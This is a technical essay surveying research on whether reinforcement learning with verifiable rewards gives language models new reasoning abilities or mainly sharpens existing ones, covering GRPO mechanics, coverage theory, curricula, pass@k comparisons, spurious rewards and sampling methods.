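In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't produce superhuman ones across many important fields, however much human data is used. New theorems and technologies are by definition missing from that data. A system that imitates people also learns their errors. They suggest that a system trained on human thought from 300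 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and could have moved beyond them only by testing its ideas against the world.

They extend the argument to RLHF, because a person who rates a cake recipe only by reading it will mark down a good idea they don't recognise. They would prefer a reward from someone who has eaten the cake. Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver repeated the argument in an interview with *WIRED* in April 2026, according to the blog post *The Shape of the Ask*.

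Sutton goes further, denying that imitation even provides a good starting point for learning from experience. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". When Patel asked whether imitation provides that starting point by letting the model get some answers right, Sutton said it did not.

Patel's reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which industrial society needed to reach solar panels. AlphaGo began with human games and still became superhuman, although its successor AlphaZero, which used none, was stronger. Models trained with RL have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel argues that no one could have trained them to that level from scratch. This seems right for language models, because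 RL can reinforce only what the model produces, and an untrained network would almost never produce a correct proof.

Patel also calls imitation a form of RL with one-token episodes, but this overlooks a difference in feedback. Imitation gives the model the right token every time, while RL only scores what the model tried. Imitation therefore teaches more per token, but RL can score an attempt that no one has written down.

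Patel and Sutton may also have had different goals in mind. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* observed that Patel was talking about science, mathematics and engineering, while Sutton's model of intelligence was the human infant.

### Where the demonstrations come from

Silver and Sutton's argument is about human data, but a model can also imitate examples that no human wrote. Li and Liu stress that the SFT loss is the same whether the examples are human answers, the model's own attempts that passed a check, solutions found by a long search or with tools, or a stronger model's output. They conclude that a comparison between SFT and RL is ill-defined unless the source of the demonstrations is specified.

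Imitation can teach a model behaviour that RL would be very unlikely to find, provided the demonstrations contain it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million, training on a single demonstration raises that probability directly and strongly, because the loss on that token is 13.8 nats. RL would need about a million attempts to sample the token once. Similarly, distillation can raise pass@k in experiments where RLVR does not, because the teacher's solutions contain steps that the student would hardly ever have tried.

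Even demonstrations from a good source have to contain the steps the student needs. Otherwise, the student can have the same trouble with its teacher that Ortega's model had with the expert. If the teacher does a calculation in one step and leaves out the working, a student that can't do it in one step learns to write down a result it can't work out.

SFT needs a solution to copy, so when no one has one, people, a search or RL must find it first. Silver and Sutton add that any fixed method of generating examples will soon fall behind a model that keeps improving. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes the founders as calling synthetic data "a big mistake". But DeepSeek-R1's training began with synthetic examples drawn from an RL-trained model, which suggests that synthetic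 data is not always a mistake.

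## How a reinforcement learning update works and where its reach ends

RL can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it. How much this limits RL depends on how the update works and on whether progress on some problems makes the model more likely to solve others.

### One update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares several attempts at the same problem with one another.

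Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and only one is correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean from its reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38.

Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The update makes each token of the correct attempt more probable in its context, including the tokens of any pointless detour, and makes the tokens of the failed attempts less probable. One group isn't enough to tell which steps mattered, but over many groups, helpful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so their probability rises overall.

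Developers often make several parameter updates from one batch of attempts, and GRPO limits how far these updates can go. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the attempt. If the limits on this ratio are 0.8 and 1.2, a token that started at 1% gets no further upward push once it reaches about 1.2%, until the model makes fresh attempts. The variant *DAPO* (2025) raises the upper limit. *What Broke & Why* explains that this lets the probabilities of rare but useful tokens grow faster. Standard GRPO also penalizes moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL.

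### Groups without a success

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no gradient. The same happens if all eight succeed. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. This makes each update more informative, but the discarded attempts still use compute, and the model still learns nothing from problems it never solves.

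At a success rate of 0.001, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, compared with 6% of groups of 64. A lone success also gets a larger advantage in a larger group (7.9 among 64 attempts), so rare successes produce strong GRPO updates when they occur. In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, the model that started at 0.5% failed to learn from exact-match rewards, but a larger model that started at 3.5% learned the quotation after about 40 steps without progress.

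Penalising failures does little to make a model more likely to take a step it hasn't tried. Suppose it chooses step A with a probability of 60%, B with 39% and C with 1%, and only C is right. When training lowers A's probability after failed attempts, B gains at least 39 times as much probability as C. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) finds that the probability taken from a failed token goes disproportionately to options that were already likely. Rewarding successes and penalising failures both tend to concentrate probability on the model's top choice.

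### The best policy under a penalty

The penalty for leaving the reference model has a precise effect in an idealised case. Let p0(y) be the reference model's probability of a response y to some prompt, R(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy q that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of q from p0. The solution is:

q(y) = p0(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

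Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so R(y) − β log(q(y)/p0(y)) must be the same for every response. Solving for q(y) gives the formula.

With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the update multiplies the weight of each correct response by e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference model answers correctly with probability 0.01, the correct responses have a total weight of 220 against 0.99 for the wrong ones, so the new probability of a correct answer is above 0.99. If the reference probability is 0.000001, the weights are about 0.022 and 1, and the new probability is only about 0.02.

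With a weaker penalty (a smaller β), a rare response can overtake a common one. Li and Liu point out that this happens when the rare response's reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it is. For odds of a million to one, that logarithm is 13.8, so with a reward advantage of 1, β has to be below about 0.072. At β = 0.05, the one-in-a-million response would rise to a probability of 99.8%.

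But the formula describes the end result of training that accounts for every possible response. GRPO learns only from the responses it samples, and it would need about a million attempts to sample this one.

### The argument of "The Invisible Leash"

Wu and colleagues use the same formula to explain why RLVR might keep a model close to where it started. They assume a right-or-wrong reward, a finite set of possible responses, a fixed reference model, and training that reaches the optimum exactly, and they treat each question separately. Under these assumptions, training multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor. A correct response that was three times as likely as another therefore remains three times as likely, and a response with zero probability stays at zero.

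This rules out less than it seems to, because a language model gives every finite response some probability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the reweighting can make very unlikely solutions likely enough to sample in practice. They also prove that, under the same assumptions, expected pass@k can't fall for any k.

Yet in their own measurements, trained models lost more problems than they gained. Real training must therefore depart from the formula, probably in part because it samples common solutions more often. In a simplified policy with one adjustable score per response, training changes each score, on average, in proportion to the response's current probability. If two correct solutions start at 3% and 1%, the first one's score rises three times as fast, so the gap between them widens. The rarer solution can end up less likely than it was before training.

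### What the base model has to cover

Theorists call the probability a base model gives to good responses its coverage. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples an algorithm needs, which rises as good responses become rarer. Their proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The algorithm can either try parameter settings blindly, which takes exponentially longer as the number of parameters grows, or sample from the base model until the response appears.

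The proof assumes that training adjusts only a final layer of weights, leaving the model's internal features fixed, and that the algorithm can get information about the model only by sampling from it. To reduce the number of reward checks, Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that samples many responses and sends for scoring only those that differ enough from the ones already scored. This could help a lot when experts do the scoring, but much less when a program does it almost for free.

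Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how pretraining produces coverage. They measure it by how often a response drawn from the data is at least N times rarer under the model than in the data. If this rate is 5% for N = 100, one in twenty responses drawn from the data is at least 100 times rarer under the model. They prove that good coverage of successful responses is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best, to work. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

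They also show that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than its loss suggests. The loss over a whole response adds up small errors at every token, so it tends to grow with length, while coverage can stay good. In an experiment with graph problems, coverage sometimes got worse even as the model's predictions kept getting closer to the data overall. A base model with a lower loss is therefore not always a better starting point for RL. These results assume that the model can represent the data distribution, and they help with a task only if the data contain good responses to it.

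Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study what happens when the base model gives the correct response little probability. If that probability is α, the number of reward checks RL needs grows roughly as 1/α. If the base model does no better than chance on a response of N tokens, each with k options, the number can grow as k^N. With 10 options and 20 tokens, that is 10^20. If the checker can judge the response after every token, the number grows only as N times k, which is 200 here. They assume frozen features and exactly one correct response per prompt.

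### Why the starting point is not a fixed limit

Wu and colleagues' argument applies to one fixed reference distribution, but ordinary RL draws new attempts after every update. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses the case where developers sample once from a fixed model and train on the stored attempts. If a solution is missing from those attempts, further training on them will not recover it.

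Many recipes also weaken or drop the penalty. *DAPO* removes it, as *ARES* (2025) notes, and so does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools in mathematics. ProRL, a recipe that Wu and colleagues tested, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model. By the formula, one round of training at β = 0.1 raises the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to about 2%. If the developers then use the new model as the reference and train again, the probability rises to 99.8%.

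None of this helps if the model never samples the answer, but success on something easier can help. Suppose a long problem has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about 6 times in a million. Even if DeepSeek had spent all 5.3 million rollouts of R1-Zero's training on such problems, it would have seen only about 31 successes.

However, the model solves one-step problems 30% of the time, so 94% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. RL can train on one-step problems immediately. If this raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time, without having trained on any ten-step problems.

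| Reliability per step | Three steps | Ten steps | Groups of eight with a ten-step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% | 0.0006% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 34% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 97% |

So after learning from a series of easier problems, a model can learn to solve one that was out of reach for the base model. The lower bounds are compatible with this. Foster and colleagues' construction has only one prompt, so the model has no easier problems to learn from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's bound covers algorithms that change how they sample as they learn, but it describes the worst case, and many real tasks share steps with easier ones.

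### Testing the ladder

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument for a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network receives the links of two chains in scrambled order and a starting point on one of the chains, and has to name the end of that chain. The reward depends only on the final answer. If enough training problems start near the end of a chain, the network learns to follow the links one by one, which also works on longer chains. If every problem starts far from the end, the network's behaviour hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

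The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. It solved 52.9% of them after training only on that difficulty, 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture from 1 to 10, which left out the test difficulty. Easy problems also helped when the researchers kept the training budget, the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed.

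This is good evidence that training on easy problems can help a model solve harder ones. It doesn't show that the easy problems made the model able to solve problems that were previously out of reach, since a model that scores 52.9% after training only on hard problems must have solved some of them during training. Training only on very easy problems also did not transfer to the hard ones.

The gaps between difficulty levels in the training set also matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses problems that differ in how many steps they need. If the training set covers difficulties smoothly, the model progresses from easier problems to slightly harder ones without anyone having to order them. Large gaps produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps in the score. Such a jump can therefore come from ordinary learning that has reached the next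 difficulty level.

The ten-step calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true in a long problem. The model may also have to plan, keep track of results and decide which step comes next. If short problems don't exercise these skills, improving each step won't be enough to solve long ones.

### Other ways to widen reach

Partial credit gives RL something to reward before the first complete success. If eight attempts all fail but one gets further than the rest, a reward for intermediate results gives that attempt a positive advantage. Clay and colleagues built such a reward for a problem from the 2025 AIME, using a language model to give credit for each of five parts of the solution. They conclude that RL can teach a model behaviour that initially had negligible probability if the reward is detailed and correct enough. However, they only had to write a reward for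 one problem, and they acknowledge that rewards for intermediate steps have had mixed results elsewhere. A poor reward can train the model to collect partial credit without ever reaching a solution.

Developers can instead shorten the problem with hints. If the prompt contains the first seven of ten steps, a model with 30% reliability per step completes the remaining three 2.7% of the time, and about a fifth of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Developers can give fewer steps as the model improves. Someone has to know the beginning of a solution, so hints are partly a way to bring demonstrations into RL.

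Search can find a solution without being given one if something can check partial solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It needs about 170,000 complete attempts, on average, to get all ten right. If it can check each step and retry only that step, it needs an average of about 33 single-step tries. RL can then train on the complete solution.

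Tools and environments can supply information the model doesn't have. A single guess at a whole number between 1 and a million has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. But if the environment replies "higher" or "lower" after each guess, a model that keeps halving the range finds the number within 20 guesses. Error messages help a programmer in much the same way. The reward still comes only at the end, but the feedback makes success likely enough for RL to reinforce the strategy that led to it.

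### Where the ladder has no first rung

Some problems have no easier version for a model to learn from first. If a model has to produce a random 20-digit password and the checker returns only "right" or "wrong", a guess with 19 correct digits gets the same reward as any other wrong guess. Practice on other passwords doesn't help either. Arbitrary facts missing from the training data, such as the name of a stranger's cat, are similar unless the model can look them up.

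RL can also stall on a reasoning problem because of one difficult step. Suppose a model performs nine of ten steps with 90% reliability each, but the last step needs an idea that it produces once in a million attempts. It solves the whole problem about 4 times in 10 million, and perfecting the other nine steps raises that only to one in a million. RL could make progress if a weaker form of the idea earned a reward on a simpler problem. Otherwise the model has to get the idea from another source, such as mid-training, a demonstration or a tool.

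The same problem can affect a whole model. Wu and colleagues think RLVR is unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A model that almost never solves even one-step problems gives RLVR almost no successes to reinforce.

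## Evidence that RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable

In principle, RL on easy problems can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Researchers test whether this happens in practice by having a base model and its RL-trained successor attempt the same problems many times. In the best-known comparison, RL made success on the first attempt much more likely, but seldom enabled the model to solve problems that the base model could not solve at all.

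### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) for up to 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, they tested the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and RL-trained versions of them. An open project had trained these versions by applying GRPO to the base models without SFT, using problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

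Each pair of models received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, choosing only among the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored higher than their base models on all six mathematics benchmarks. The base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Two models trained with other recipes started up to 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but they also fell behind with more attempts.

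The curves also crossed in programming and in mathematics problems with images. These tests started from models that had already been instruction-tuned or distilled, because RL on a pure base model was unstable.

The RL-trained models also solved fewer individual problems than the models they started from. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

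A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL-trained model had one for four of six.

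### Six algorithms and a longer run

A poor choice of algorithm could also explain the result. Yue and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms, using 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and eight attempts per problem. They tested the models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. The last row shows GRPO after 450 training steps instead of 150.

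| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, longer run | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

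All six RL algorithms more than doubled the model's first-attempt score on Omni-MATH, but that score stayed at least 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. So RL had not made the model reliable even on problems the base model could already solve.

The table is weaker evidence that RL narrows what a model can solve. After the shorter runs, all six models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three matched or slightly beat it on Omni-MATH. The differences were only a few problems, so coverage hardly changed. The longer run reduced coverage by about 5 points on Omni-MATH.

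### Perplexity and distillation

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to generate the RL-trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the model assigns the text a high probability per token. The RL-trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own most typical solutions. They concluded from this that the base model could already produce these reasoning paths.

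The test covered only two AIME problems, and a solution can have low perplexity even if it contains a very unlikely step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token adds 13.8 to the total negative log-probability but only 0.0138 to the average, so perplexity rises by 1.4%. The base model would need about a million attempts to take that step. Repeated sampling is therefore much better evidence than perplexity.

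Unlike the RL-trained models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored well above its base model at every k tested. So a small model can learn to solve more problems than it did in the RL runs. But the teacher was a much larger model that had also gone through extensive RL, so the comparison doesn't show how much of what the student learned came from the teacher's pretraining and how much from the teacher's RL.

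### What RL picks out of the pretraining data

The developers of Qwen2.5 have not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check which solutions it was trained on. To avoid this problem, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data included mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems. Two collections contained solutions in code, each in its own style, and the third contained solutions in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which collection a model was imitating.

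They then ran RL on GSM8K questions. Within the first pass through the questions, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the style of one of them, TinyGSM. Most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training.

After RL, models usually wrote in the style that had worked best before RL, even if it had not been the most common one. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in another code style and 28% in TinyGSM's, but still switched to TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of the other code style in the pretraining data, the model switched to that style instead, and accuracy fell. The 1-billion-parameter models mostly used ordinary language after RL. The result of RL thus depended on model size and the pretraining mixture as well as the reward.

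RL did more than choose a style. After RL on grade-school problems, one of the larger models improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on the harder MATH-500. Its pretraining had included synthetic problems resembling those in MATH. A model pretrained with TinyGSM as its only source of solved problems gained less, from 4.8% to 9.6%. On recent AIME problems, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@64 improved, so RL broadened the range of problems solved within 64 attempts instead of narrowing it.

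### Entropy collapse

RL tends to make a model's attempts more alike. Researchers measure this with entropy, the average negative log-probability of the model's choices. A model that picks between two approaches with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, which falls to 0.20 if training moves the probabilities to 95% and 5%. Researchers call an early, lasting drop in entropy "entropy collapse". The model then rarely tries the second approach, so RL can rarely reward it.

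Yue and colleagues tested whether low entropy explains the crossing curves. On the AMC23 competition problems, the base model's entropy was 0.47 and the RL-trained model's was 0.22. They raised the RL-trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased its entropy to 0.47. Its pass@k improved a little, so reduced variety is part of the explanation, but pass@k stayed below the base model's even at the same entropy.

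Developers also try to preserve variety during training, with mixed results:

- **More room for rare tokens.** *DAPO* provides this with its higher upper limit on updates, but in the comparison of six algorithms it had the lowest pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test.
- **More attempts per problem.** When Yue and colleagues increased the number from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, though this run was too short to converge.
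- **A penalty for leaving the starting model.** Zhao and colleagues increased this penalty tenfold, and the model kept some of its other solution styles. Its pass@64 stayed stable and its pass@1 was about the same. But in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, a small penalty led to a much lower pass@128 than no penalty.

High entropy is not useful in itself. At temperatures above 1, the base model's solutions became less coherent and its scores fell. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes entropy as stabilising training but unable to replace an informative reward.

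### Rewards without information

If RL mainly draws out existing abilities, a poor reward might sometimes be enough to improve a model's performance. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several replacements for the correct answer key. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
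| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever produced that gain must already have been in the model. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's solutions contained code. Of these, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its solutions contained code.

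Writing code more often can explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards. If solutions with and without code each stayed as accurate as before, writing code every time would raise the score to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points.

The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how random rewards can favour a model's existing habits by strengthening common choices more than rare ones. GRPO limits the relative change in a token's probability in each round of updates. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it, while a rare token reaches it after a small increase.

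The result depends heavily on the model. Spurious rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo models, and OLMo2-7B improved only when rewarded for correct answers. Some of the Qwen models' gains could also come from memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links these gains to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) warns that contaminated test data make such results unreliable. On AIME 2025, whose problems were released after the models' training data was collected, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

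The measured gain from RL also depends on how the model was prompted before RL. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to outperform the model before RL when the latter is given a few worked examples in its prompt. Otherwise, a better prompt might have produced much of the apparent gain.

### Similar gains from sampling alone

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed only how they sampled from the model, without training it. They raised the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescaled the results to sum to 1, which makes likely responses much more likely. The method needs no reward or correct answers.

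The method differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. The second has a probability of 60% and splits evenly between two continuations, so each of its complete responses has a probability of 30%. Raising the probabilities of the two beginnings to the fourth power and renormalizing gives the first beginning a probability of about 16%. Doing the same with the probabilities of the complete responses gives it about 61%, because it leads to the most likely response.

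Karan and Du approximate this distribution because listing every possible response is infeasible. The model writes part of a response, then rewrites it from a random point onward. The algorithm randomly keeps one of the two versions, favouring the likelier one. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with one final answer per problem. HumanEval contains programming problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. The GRPO model was trained on MATH problems.

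| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpening complete responses | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sharpening came close to GRPO in mathematics and science and beat it in programming. It also kept more variety in its answers. On MATH500, it beat GRPO when allowed more than one attempt per problem and matched the base model when allowed many. Lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score by about 19 points, so a gain of that size from RL is weak evidence that a model has learned something new. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) describes most of RL's effect in its experiments as "temperature distillation", meaning that training builds the effect of a lower temperature into the model.

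This is strong evidence of elicitation on these benchmarks, since every solution came from the original model. But the method works only when that model assigns good solutions a relatively high probability. It would not help with solutions the model assigns an extremely low probability, and those are the cases where RL would have to teach something new.

### Did the base models guess?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates how well base models reason. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts can reach the correct one through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

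They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. They could not read every solution, so they had a smaller reasoning model check each one several times. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study, but with CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have seen in training.

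RL can improve reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 20% of attempts reason correctly. If 90% of those attempts reach the right answer, but only 10% of flawed ones do, the average reward is 0.26. Correct reasoning averages 0.9, well above that, so training makes it more likely and flawed reasoning less likely. This doesn't work if flawed reasoning reaches the right answer as often as sound reasoning does. After 180 steps of a training run that Wen and colleagues examined, many correct answers to easy questions still had flawed reasoning.

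Guessing doesn't explain all the crossing curves. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the new measure showed little benefit from RL, because the base model soon found sound solutions, and on Minerva it showed none. Yue and colleagues' curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. But Wen and colleagues cite an RL-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, that stayed ahead of its starting model on a newer set of programming problems. Their new measure uses a model to judge solutions, and this judge may favour the tidier ones that RL-trained models write. Their AIME result is therefore good evidence that RL makes sound reasoning more common, but weaker evidence that the base model couldn't produce it.

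### Longer training and less familiar tasks

Many of the RL runs in these comparisons were short and used only mathematics, which the base models already knew well. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts, leaving only 19 problems for testing whether RL could teach it anything new.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for much longer and report that this produced reasoning strategies the base model could not reach even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, the *ProRL* researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before the models could explore enough and had covered only one field. Liu, Diao and colleagues also acknowledged that pass@k sometimes fell in their own model.

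More training alone is not enough. In the longer run by Yue and colleagues, coverage of the Omni-MATH problems fell as training continued. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's progress slowed after thousands of steps and its performance sometimes began to decline. The researchers then tried more attempts per problem instead of more steps.

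An ability that seems new when models get a few attempts at each problem may not seem new when they get thousands, as with the dice problems in Wu and colleagues' study. Longer training can usefully expand the range of problems a model solves within a practical number of attempts, but proving that the model couldn't have used a strategy before that training takes very extensive sampling.

### RL before supervised fine-tuning

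In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues suggest that the narrowing comes from what happens before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. From each copy they trained one model with SFT alone, one with SFT followed by RL, and one with RL directly.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL without SFT raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 rose as well. When SFT came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 and RL then reduced it slightly. The researchers think this is because SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refined these, whereas without SFT the model had to find its own.

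However, direct RL generally ended with about the same pass@32 as SFT followed by RL. The main difference was that direct RL started from a weak model rather than one SFT had already improved. The experiment therefore shows that RL can widen a weak model's coverage, but not that the usual order, SFT before RL, reduces the finished model's coverage.

Several details limit the result further. With less than about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed depending on the random seed, and the reported scores come from successful runs. The researchers gave the copies without RL training eight worked examples in the prompt and gave the RL-trained models none. They also stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the curves in the earlier study crossed only after more than 32.

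The models that Yue and colleagues tested in mathematics had gone through RL without SFT, so the order of training can't by itself explain those results. But if Qwen2.5 had seen many worked solutions in pretraining, they could have had the same effect as SFT. Bansal and colleagues also found that direct RL was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining considerably increased the gain from RL, while making the model four times larger did not. This supports the view that RL depends on what a model learns in pretraining, even when RL widens coverage.

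### Larger models and agents

In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues extended their comparison to models with 72 billion parameters and to Magistral Medium, a June 2025 model trained with RL alone that was close to the frontier in reasoning. They again found many problems that only the base model could solve and very few that only the RL-trained model could.

Newer base models can do more before any RL. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that two recent base models, with 35 and 120 billion parameters, can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, though sometimes only rarely. This gives RL more occasional successes to reinforce, but also makes it harder to find problems that could show RL has taught a new ability.

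In all these comparisons, the model receives one problem and no outside information before it answers. Agents that use tools over many turns, however, receive new information as they work. Yue and colleagues name this kind of interaction as one possible way past the limit they observed. A fair test would have to give the base model the same tools and number of turns. Otherwise, gains from the tools and extra turns would be mistaken for something RL had taught.

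### What crossing curves can show

When the base model catches up, most of the RL-trained model's advantage on that benchmark must come from greater reliability. But a pass@k curve averages over problems, so it can hide new abilities. Suppose a base model solves each of 80 problems 5% of the time and never solves another 20. After RL, the model solves 75 problems 90% of the time, 70 from the first group and five from the second, and never solves the other 25. Its pass@1 rises from 4% to 67.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 80 problems and the RL-trained model 75, so the curves cross even though the RL-trained model solves five problems that the base model never does.

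To check for this, Yue and colleagues compared the base and RL-trained models problem by problem and found few problems that only the RL-trained model solved. This is stronger evidence that RL elicits existing abilities than the crossing of the pass@k curves. When the RL-trained model fails on a problem that the base model solves, it may still be able to solve it, but too rarely for a correct solution to appear in the sample.

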